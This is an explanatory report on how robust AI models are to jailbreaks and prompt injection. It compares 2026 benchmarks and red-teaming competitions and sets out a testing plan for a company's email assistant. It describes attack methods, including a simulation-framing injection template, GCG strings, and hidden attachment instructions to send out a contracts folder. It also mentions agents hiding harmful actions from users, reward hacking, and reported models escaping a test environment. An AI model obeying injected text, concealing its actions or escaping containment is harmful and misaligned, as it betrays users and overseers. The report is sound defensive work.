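In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested how easily a malicious user can get dangerous help from a model (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers ran the same jailbreaks against four flagship models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They gathered 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

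Every attack went through up to three rounds in each domain. To pass all three, it had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests, then at least half of another 24, and finally at least three quarters of all 72. FAR.AI calls an attack that passes the last round a *universal jailbreak*, because an attacker can reuse it for most requests in that domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
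|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figure is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's tools. It depends largely on how often a random attack works. About one in 16 worked against Grok 4.5 and one in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found nothing for the other two models, so FAR.AI could only estimate a lower bound on the cost. Zero successes in 1,000 attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence.

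FAR.AI cautions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the figure measures how hard a jailbreak is to find and is not a market price. Attackers without the same tools would face different costs. The count of successes is more likely to be too low than too high, because the three automated evaluators that scored the responses missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses when FAR.AI checked them against 600 human labels. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

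The test also excludes adaptive attacks, which are often the most powerful. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reports that testers eventually broke every system he covers, although for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. He also reports that scores on capability benchmarks explain only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097), so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to jailbreak.

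FAR.AI published its results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets operational help with weapons or cyberattacks. The required defences are already public and several developers use them in production, so a model that fails is behind current practice. A model can pass and still be insecure, because the standard omits many attacks, other kinds of harm, and failures unrelated to misuse.

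In this test, expert attacks were stronger than random ones but mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of the two kinds of attack across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, and found a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A new version of a model can still improve in one domain and not in another. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they produced at least as many on the newer model.

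The leaderboard is weak evidence about how well the email assistant would resist hidden instructions. FAR.AI sent its attacks as chat messages from the user and did not run the models as agents. Safeguards against weapons misuse can also look for dangerous subject matter, which an instruction to forward a contract does not contain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, an older model it also tested. But on the injection benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 card, Sol did much worse than Opus 4.8 (20.0% against 5.5%). FAR.AI's test could not have revealed that kind of difference.

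### One message or a conversation

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), who work for the technology company Cisco, tested whether a model that resists a single hostile message also resists attacks over a conversation. They studied 15 closed models, counting two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast separately. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the researchers made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. They measured the share of prompts or attacks that achieved the attacker's goal.

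Single-turn success ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn success from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table gives ten of the 15 results. The single-turn and multi-turn rates for Nova Micro and Claude Opus 4.6 come from SC Media, and the single-turn rate for Nova Lite is calculated from the difference Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
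| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off are almost tied in the first column but have the best and worst results in the second. Conley and Chang correctly conclude that single-turn success is not a reliable proxy for resistance over several turns, but the three Amazon models account for much of the reordering. The rank correlation between the columns is only about 0.47 across all ten rows, and it rises to 0.86 without Amazon's models. A single-turn score would have put the other seven in roughly the right order but badly understated how often some of them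 fail in conversation.

The study also leaves unclear how much of the change comes from conversation itself, because the single-turn and multi-turn sets are different collections of attacks. Cisco's team chose many of the prompts because they were known to work. In the single-turn set, success rates were highest for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Amazon's models may be more permissive on subjects like these, which would make them look worse in the first column than in the second.

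*APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that authorise payments, illustrates how much the mix of attacks can affect results. Across the six attack categories it compares, multi-turn attacks caused an unpermitted transfer about 14 times as often as single-turn ones. Nearly all of that difference came from one category, in which the attacker supplied forged receipts. In that category, 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts. In the other five categories together, multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often, a ratio based on 18 successes against 9. For this reason, the paper recommends reporting results by technique.

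Conley and Chang break down their multi-turn results by attack strategy. The attacks' average success rate across the models varied only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but for every strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off did badly against all five strategies, so its poor average does not come from one unusual weakness.

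Turning reasoning on changed a Grok model's result over several turns by 44.83 points, nearly twice the 23-point range across the twelve most resistant models. A Grok customer could therefore gain more by changing this setting than a company could by choosing among those twelve. Models within one family also differed widely, with GPT-5.4 failing about twice as often over several turns as its smaller and cheaper variants, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano.

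Cisco concludes that if no model is safe under repeated attack, protection has to come from outside the model, and it mentions its own product for this, Cisco AI Defense. The conclusion may well be correct, but Cisco has a commercial interest in it. The study tested models without a customer's system prompt, filters or other controls, so it does not show how much such products would help.

### Refusing too much

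All of the tests so far would give a perfect score to a model that refused every request, even though it would be useless as an email assistant. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tried to correct for this in the Safety Index it launched on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the score as a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests on similar subjects, with more weight given to refusals. The score draws on five sets of tests, including one that applies common jailbreak techniques.

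The weight given to refusing harmful requests in a combined score can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals count for two thirds of the score, B wins by 91.7 to 89.3. If they count for four fifths, A wins by 93.2 to 91.0. Both weights are reasonable, but they suit different buyers. A company whose customers write about medicines or pesticides will lose many legitimate enquiries with model A, and it will learn more from the two separate rates than from the combined score.

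Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on computers and the abuse of children. It drew these from a broader Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, developed with Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners, which covers cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The index leaves out bias and manipulation because the right response is often a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. Malicious tool calls are also planned for later. So for now, the company can learn little from a high score about an assistant that searches confidential files and sends email.

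Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers. This is meant to reproduce the choices of a motivated attacker, who can download an open-weight model and leave out the filters but has to get past whatever a closed model's developer has installed. The comparison is fair for assessing misuse in the world at large, but less fair for comparing finished products, because a company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filter.

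Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, nevertheless argues that companies hosting an open-weight model will want to know that it is reasonably aligned by default. That seems sensible, since the company has to supply any protection the model lacks.

### How much of the gap belongs to the model?

These comparisons depend a good deal on the products and tests involved, as well as on the models. FAR.AI's results, for example, reflect both a model's training and any filters its developer runs around it. Safeguards of this kind cut successful browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 about sixtyfold. The tracker's best and worst injection results are about fortyfold apart. Differences in filters could in principle produce a gap that large, although nothing in the published figures suggests that they explain most of this one.

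The harness is a less convincing explanation for the gaps within the FAR.AI and Cisco studies, since each used the same setup for all its models. But FAR.AI did vary the reasoning effort, first screening Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high. Timm and colleagues argue that this did not affect the comparison, because they used the lower setting only for models on which they found no universal jailbreaks. Using one level throughout would have been better, since reasoning affects attacks unpredictably.

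Differences in test design are a reason not to merge rankings, even when their labels match. Anthropic reported that attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of scenarios within 15 attempts, and that Opus 5.5 did at least as well on every injection test. The tracker, which is also from Gray Swan and uses 15 attacks, ranks Gemini 4 Argon ahead of Anthropic's models, at 2.3%. Combining the two sources would put Opus 5.5 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, reversing the tracker's order, most likely because the attacks, scenarios or settings differ.

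For a company choosing a supplier, whether a gap between models will persist in its own product matters more than what caused it. Even after allowing for that uncertainty, a difference as large as 2.3% against 94.3% is a strong reason to prefer one model, while 2.3% against 2.5% is no reason to prefer either.

### A separate entry for each property

Because models rank differently on different properties, the company needs a profile with a separate entry for each property. In an overall safety score, a model's refusals to discuss weapons could offset its poor resistance to injection. Some outside testers already separate their scores to a degree. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5, give one score for common injection and jailbreak attacks and another for agents under attack.

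| Property | Where to look first | Importance for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Gray Swan's injection results | High, because strangers write the text it reads |
| Completing tasks without cheating | Gray Swan's reward-hacking results | High if it closes enquiries by itself, lower if staff check them |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | FAR.AI's results by domain; Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn results | Moderate, because a stranger could use the inbox as a free chatbot |
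| Answering harmless requests | The harmless-request rate in Artificial Analysis' index | Moderate, because a wrongly refused customer gets no help |

Each entry should also record the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts, and whether the developer's filters were running. If nobody has tested the version the company plans to use, the company should leave the entry blank rather than borrow a figure from another model in the same family, because those figures can differ widely. For example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a reward-hacking rate of 62.8%, while its Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0%.

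## Do attacks that work on one model work on others?

A company that finds no test results for its chosen model could still estimate how that model would do, provided that attacks developed on one model also work on others, which researchers call *transfer*. If transfer were complete, one set of attacks could test every model, and separate profiles would add little. But transfer depends heavily on direction. Attacks found on highly resistant models usually work on weaker ones, while attacks found on weak models mostly fail on resistant ones.

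The best evidence comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026.

### How the competition worked

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, with $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (such as email assistants), coding agents and agents that operate a computer. Participants chose a scenario and a model, whose name Gray Swan had hidden, then wrote text for the agent to find in its data, such as a product review or a project's documentation.

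An attack succeeded only if software verified that the agent took the harmful action and a language model then judged that the agent's visible response hid this from the user. If the agent forwarded a private file and told the user about it, the attack failed.

Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a stranger emailing a company would know much less. Gray Swan also asked for vendors' filters to be off and ran most models without reasoning. It therefore treats the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance. They may not be an upper bound for a product where the attack doesn't have to be hidden from anyone, because the competition did not count harmful actions that the agent disclosed.

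Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and an Anthropic model performed best. Hiding the models' names made it harder for participants to favour a particular developer, but the scenarios could still have suited one developer's training better than another's.

### The gap between models

Participants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5% of about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The final results exclude four other scenarios that Gray Swan had used in a pilot. Uneven effort probably does not explain the gap, because the more vulnerable models did not attract more attackers and the models' ranking stayed largely stable throughout.

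Overall, attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents, in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. But the models with the best and worst results, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both weakest in computer use. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% for computer use and 0.6% for tool use. The email assistant calls tools, so the tool-use rates are the closer comparison.

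Even those rates are probably too low for the assistant. Nobody reads its replies before they go out, so an attack can succeed without being concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the concealment check, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed the check, so its published rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. When all harmful actions are counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is about eight times Opus 4.5's, rather than seventeen times.

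### Does a more capable model resist better?

Gray Swan compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on more capable models, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Capability accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation (r² is about 0.10), much as Xander Davies found for jailbreaks. For example, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2, although both models score around 85% on GPQA Diamond.

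Thirteen models are too few to establish whether there is a correlation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is consistent with a fairly strong negative correlation or with none.

Dziemian concludes that a model's family predicts its resistance to attacks far better than its capability does. Within the Claude family, though, more capable models were also more resistant, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic later found a similar order among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on the successor benchmark. An attacker had a 20.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Sol, the most capable variant, compared with 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

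This pattern has exceptions. Sol did barely better than the older GPT-5.5, at 20.8%. In Anthropic's browser test, with thinking on and no added safeguards, attacks on the mid-sized Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.93% of attempts, well below the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. A model family's resistance to attacks can also change between generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the Arena, but iAfrica reports that two Gemini 4 models now have the best results against injection in Gray Swan's tracker.

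Other work from 2026 also suggests that capability plays only a modest role. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, found that larger Llama and Gemma models resisted attacks better than smaller ones, but that size had no consistent effect overall. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that larger models in a family rarely improved in both resistance to injection and fidelity to the material they processed, and tended to gain one at the expense of the other.

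*AgentPerturb* (2026) studied disturbances that no attacker had designed and found a weak tendency for more capable models to cope better, with large exceptions. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on a general capability index, but on one benchmark, one model's losses under disturbance were more than ten times the other's.

### Weaknesses that models share

The Arena results also give a team reason to expect the same attacks whatever model it picks. Participants broke all 13 models, sometimes with nearly identical texts. To find these, Gray Swan converted each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and linked attacks whose lists were very similar. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all variations on one template that presents the agent's situation as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine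 models.

Dziemian calls this a universal attack, which slightly overstates the result. Twenty-one scenarios and nine models make 189 pairings, and the 63 successful attacks cover at most a third of them. One participant wrote all 63, so they also reflect which scenarios and models that person chose to try. Still, that person made the same idea work on nine models, often by changing only a few words, which would be very unlikely if each model had only its own weaknesses. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 also rose sharply when participants discovered templates that transferred widely.

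The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions. That fits the fact that no language model has separate channels for instructions and data.

### Reading the transfer matrix

Gray Swan measured transfer by rerunning successful attacks on models they weren't written for. It first removed duplicates and kept at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This left 2,679 attacks, of which 344 had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus 4.5. It then ran each attack once against all 13 models and two additional ones, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. It skipped the computer-use attacks for models that cannot read images.

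The results form a grid, or transfer matrix. Each row holds the attacks that originally broke one model, and each column stands for a model on which Gray Swan reran them. A cell gives the share of the row's attacks that worked on the column's model. These are some of the rows:

| Model that the attacks originally broke | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
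| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks often fail even when someone repeats them on the model they originally broke. In the Claude and GPT families, at least half of the reruns on the original model succeeded. The Opus 4.5 attacks in the first row therefore did roughly as well on some other models as many attacks do on their original model. That row covers only 44 attacks, so each percentage in it is uncertain by about 12 to 15 points either way.

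Only 2.5% of the whole collection, or about 67 attacks, worked on Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those had first succeeded against Opus 4.5 itself, so attacks that first succeeded against the other twelve models worked on it less than 2% of the time. On Qwen3 VL, 53% of the collection worked. A team that chooses a resistant model therefore gets real protection against reused attacks, though the model is still vulnerable to someone who attacks it directly.

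*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) estimates from an earlier Gray Swan competition that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model. Such a range can mislead if it omits which model the attacks came from. In the Arena, the transfer rate to Opus 4.5 was zero for attacks from Qwen3 VL and over 10% for attacks from Sonnet 4.5.

Gray Swan argues that the asymmetry arises because attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit basic weaknesses in instruction following, whereas attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies. This may be true, but differences in strength alone would produce much the same grid. If an attack works whenever its strength exceeds a model's resistance, any attack that breaks Opus 4.5 would also work on all the weaker models, but few of those that broke Qwen3 VL would work on Opus 4.5. A team therefore cannot tell from the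 asymmetry alone whether resistant models have different weaknesses or just fewer of them.

Attacks that crack the most robust model succeed 44% of the time on the least susceptible target. Dziemian's warning that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything" is therefore too strong for a single attack. An attacker who can try several such attacks has better odds.

### When the test attacks come from weak models

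People who attacked Opus 4.5 directly broke it in more than a third of the scenarios, but almost all of the 276 attacks that broke Qwen3 VL would probably fail against it. If the company builds its email assistant on Opus 4.5 and tests it with those 276 attacks, it might wrongly conclude that hidden instructions are not a problem. The company can use weak attacks to rule out a model that falls for them, but passing is poor evidence that a model will resist a more skilled attacker.

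Published attacks may be selected because they don't transfer to other models. Gray Swan released 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, chosen because they worked on none of the competition's closed models, so that publishing them would not endanger commercial products. They are useful for checking that a test runs correctly and for screening weaker open-weight models. But a company that runs them on one of the competition's closed models will get an attack success rate near zero because of how Gray Swan selected them.

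The successor benchmark in Anthropic's card has the opposite selection, using attacks chosen because they transfer well. This makes it a harder test, but it also means that the benchmark largely measures shared weaknesses and could miss a flaw that only one model has. The benchmark is also harder on any model that participants attacked while the collection was being built, so Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable.

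### Transfer in later studies

Attacks that software builds by probing a model's internals seem to transfer to other models much less well than the Arena's attacks, which came from people. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used a method called GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to obey an injected instruction. It built the strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and reused them elsewhere without further adjustment. One version built a string for a single task, and the other built a universal string meant to work across tasks.

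| Target model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The strings largely failed on models outside the Qwen family, though they partly worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that a company switching to a larger model from the same family should not expect the old model's weaknesses to disappear, even if the new one is considerably more resistant.

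Jailbreaks also become less effective when moved to another model, though less sharply. *JailBound* (2026) built jailbreaks on another Qwen model and reports an average success rate of 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below the rates on several open-weight models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks from smaller open-weight models did poorly against the largest one, and recommends using large open-weight models to find attacks that transfer.

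An attack sometimes works better on a model the attacker never practised on than on the one used to develop it. *NameTrap* (2026), which studies attacks that lead coding agents to write insecure code, compared 261 pairings of a source model with a different target. In 68 of them (26.1%), the attack did better on the target than on its source.

All these comparisons used fixed attacks. A real attacker can also use what he learned from one model to write new attacks for another, and so can software. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write injections against one leading model and found that it also succeeded against others it had not attacked in training. A developer can therefore protect its model against an existing collection of attacks and still leave it vulnerable to new ones from the same person or program.

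The attackers in *Heads of Security* (2026) were language models trained on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each produced one set of 100 injections for use on other models. One set succeeded 91% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 75% on the larger GPT-OSS-120B, but rates on other targets varied widely. The paper notes that a low rate does not show that a model would resist attacks adapted to it.

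An attack may fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to the model. *INFUSE* took attacks that had worked in one coding harness and replayed them in two others, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Of 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of that loss, since many of the Arena's attacks also failed on a second try. But the two new harnesses also gave the model structured tools instead of a single command line, and *INFUSE* warns that rankings of models may not hold across harnesses. The company's harness will differ from any researcher's, so the company cannot assume that an attack which failed in a published test will also fail against its assistant.

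### How far the data support system-level defence

The Arena's organisers conclude that training models to resist injection is not enough. They call for defences in the surrounding system, in particular designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. The competition supports their conclusion about training well. All 13 models failed when tested without filters, and Dziemian reports that participants kept breaking them at a roughly constant rate. Some later successes probably reused known templates in new scenarios, so the steady rate does not prove that there is an endless supply of new weaknesses, only that three weeks of attacks did not exhaust the old ones.

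The second part goes beyond the data. No participant attacked an agent with the restrictions the organisers recommend, so the results cannot show how well those restrictions work or how much less useful they make an agent. Gray Swan also sells automated attack testing and monitoring for agents, and its announcement ends with an offer of a demonstration.

CAISI puts more weight on the differences between models, saying that competitions and comparative tests can inform users about the risk profiles of models they might adopt. For the email assistant, choosing Opus 4.5 over Gemini 2.5 Pro would have reduced successful tool-use attacks by a factor of about 15 under the competition's conditions.

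## How can a team test a candidate model in its own application?

Published attack rates come from other people's scenarios and harnesses, and an attack that works in one harness often fails in another. The company has to run the model in its own email assistant to learn how it will behave there.

Official guidance covers part of this testing. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide for deployers as well as developers, but it covers only automated benchmarks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out red-teaming and agents, but its advice on comparing and grading models still applies to the email assistant. For attacks, the company has to draw on the work of researchers who have tested agents.

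### Start with the actions that would hurt

The team first lists what the assistant must never do, as actions that software can check for. The list might include sending a confidential file outside the company, showing one customer's data to another, and promising a refund. "Being manipulated" is not a useful entry, because no program can check for it. *How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026) also defines an attacker's goal by its outcome, whatever trick led to it. Such a list stays usable when attackers invent new methods.

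Each action then needs several scenarios. AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich, combines a legitimate task for the agent with a harmful task hidden in data the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The company can build similar scenarios from the kind of mail it receives. For example, a customer asks about a delivery, and the attachment contains hidden instructions to send the contracts folder to an outside address.

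A team should record a separate result for each attack task, because an average doesn't show which ones are likely to succeed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet against five such tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. The file theft rarely worked, but the agent often ran a malicious script, which can enable many other attacks.

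### Change only the model

Every candidate model should get the same system prompt, tools, files and mail, or the company cannot tell whether a difference comes from the model. But identical prompts can be unfair, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. NAAIMES recommends identical scoring in every case, but says that how far to standardise prompts should depend on the purpose of the test.

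In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) at EPAM Systems, a software services company, test models inside small working copies of real applications. They show that the effect of a prompt can be unpredictable. One configuration change raised accuracy at classifying users' requests by 4.6 percentage points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 on a second and made no difference on a third. A team could therefore compare all its candidates under one prompt, then tune the prompt for the best two and test them again. The second test would measure each model in combination with its tuned prompt.

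The test should run on an isolated copy of the assistant, with dummy accounts and a mail server that doesn't deliver messages. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An email assistant is unlikely to do that, but the test is designed to make it leak confidential files, so it shouldn't include real ones.

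The company also has to decide how permissive the tools should be. Hofer and his co-authors built a personnel assistant whose salary lookup returns any employee's record without checking who is asking, so only the model's refusal protects the data. This setup is good for comparing models but shows little about a finished product with proper access checks. The company should therefore test the chosen model again with the permissions it plans to use in production.

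### Fixed attacks first, then adaptive ones

A fixed set of attacks is cheap to run and tests every candidate the same way. The company can start with a ready-made set such as Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, which can also run the ordinary tasks without attacks. A model that fails these tests is a poor choice, and the company can drop it before spending more.

Passing a test of known attacks is weaker evidence than failing one, because new attacks may still succeed. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red-teamers write new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The red-teamers developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks, and CAISI measured them on office tasks it had held back.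 The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments. The model is old, so neither percentage is much of a guide to current models, but a team can copy the method. That includes holding back some tasks, to check whether the attacks work beyond the tasks they were developed on.

Each finalist needs its own adaptive attacks, since attacks developed on a weak model mostly fail on a resistant one. The attackers should also get the same time and number of attempts for each model, because a model that is attacked less will look safer.

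The company should also repeat its attacks. When CAISI tried each of the five harmful tasks 25 times, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### Ordinary mail

Grynets and colleagues check their tests with a "null agent" that does nothing. If it earns a good score, the score is measuring the wrong thing. A null agent would score well on attack tests alone, so the company also needs to test the model on a few hundred ordinary messages. These will show how often the model completes the work, does something harmful that nobody asked for, or refuses for no good reason.

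Ordinary emails often contain instructions that the assistant should follow, such as a customer's request to "please resend my invoice". A model that treats every request in an email as an attack would do very well on injection tests but frustrate customers. The sample should also include harmless messages on awkward subjects, such as a forgotten password, a pesticide order or a threat to call a lawyer.

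The team should check what happened in the mailbox and the files, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. In one of EPAM's applications, models converted database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The researchers compared 216 converted pieces with a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct. The other 108 may also have been correct, but nobody should have counted them as successes.

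### Testing one model call

Running a whole agent many times is slow and expensive. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) introduces a cheaper method, the b3 benchmark, developed by the AI security company Lakera with ETH Zürich, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. An agent calls its model repeatedly, and each call contains everything the model has to work with at that moment. Testers can therefore freeze the agent at a vulnerable point, insert an attack and examine only the model's next output.

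They call this frozen moment a *threat snapshot*. It consists of the agent's state, including the full text about to go to the model, the point where the attack is inserted, and a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the attacker's goal. The test doesn't run any tools, so the team doesn't have to build them.

The benchmark covers ten invented applications. The one most like the email assistant is a legal assistant that can send email and retrieves a poisoned court filing. The attacker wants it to send out protected witness information. Each application comes in three versions: one with a weak system prompt, one with a stronger prompt and more harmless text around the attack, and one in which the model also acts as a judge to catch attacks.

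The researchers gathered attacks through an online game with 947 players. The game randomly assigned each player to one of seven models and scored every attempt, so players could improve their attacks. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and 10,935 of them succeeded. The researchers reran the successful ones on all seven models and kept the strongest 210. These averaged 0.56 on the scoring scale, while the attacks in the public dataset averaged 0.18. The researchers withheld the best attacks, partly to stop developers from training against them.

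Each application has 21 of the chosen attacks. The test runs each attack five times against the model in each of the application's three versions, which comes to 3,150 calls for the ten applications. The model's vulnerability score is the average over repeats, attacks and snapshots, and lower is better. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the five repeats of each attack, so they cover the randomness of the model's answers but not the luck in which attacks the players found.

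Bazinska and colleagues tested 31 models. Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Claude Opus 4.1, all with reasoning on, were the most secure. Reasoning made most models that offered it more secure, but made two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, slightly less so. Larger models in a family were more secure than smaller ones only with reasoning on, and then only slightly, mainly between the smallest versions and the next size up. The benefit of reasoning is a tendency across models, with exceptions. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8, thinking made attacks more successful, so the company still has to test models in its own setting.

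The models' ranking changed with the type of task, which supports choosing a model for a particular use. The paper's example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked 13th overall but first on content safety, is less convincing because the content-safety ranking is based on a single application, a mental-health chatbot that attackers tried to make swear.

Bazinska and colleagues also checked whether ten other snapshots would have given a similar ranking. They used a language model to adapt the attacks to the new snapshots, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.75. When they adapted the attacks back to the original snapshots, the correlation was 0.57, and about one random ranking in ten would correlate that strongly. They take these results as evidence that their ten snapshots are representative enough. This evidence is fairly weak, and a team that can write snapshots of its own application should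 test on those rather than rely on the published ranking.

### Following the whole run

Hofer and his co-authors at the security company Snyk object to grading a single call, because the harmful action may come three steps later, the model may reach the same result through a different tool, or the damage may be a side effect of something else. A single-call test can miss attacks like the one that made Claude Code run an outsider's program through a series of harmless-looking steps. Bazinska and colleagues suggest dividing long attacks into a series of snapshots, but they accept that this may be difficult, and they list how an attack spreads beyond one step as future work.

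Snyk's method runs each agent to completion. It uses four kinds of agent: a chatbot, a coding agent, a personnel assistant, and a personal assistant that handles email, calendars and payments. For each kind, it keeps the prompt, tools and data fixed and changes only the model.

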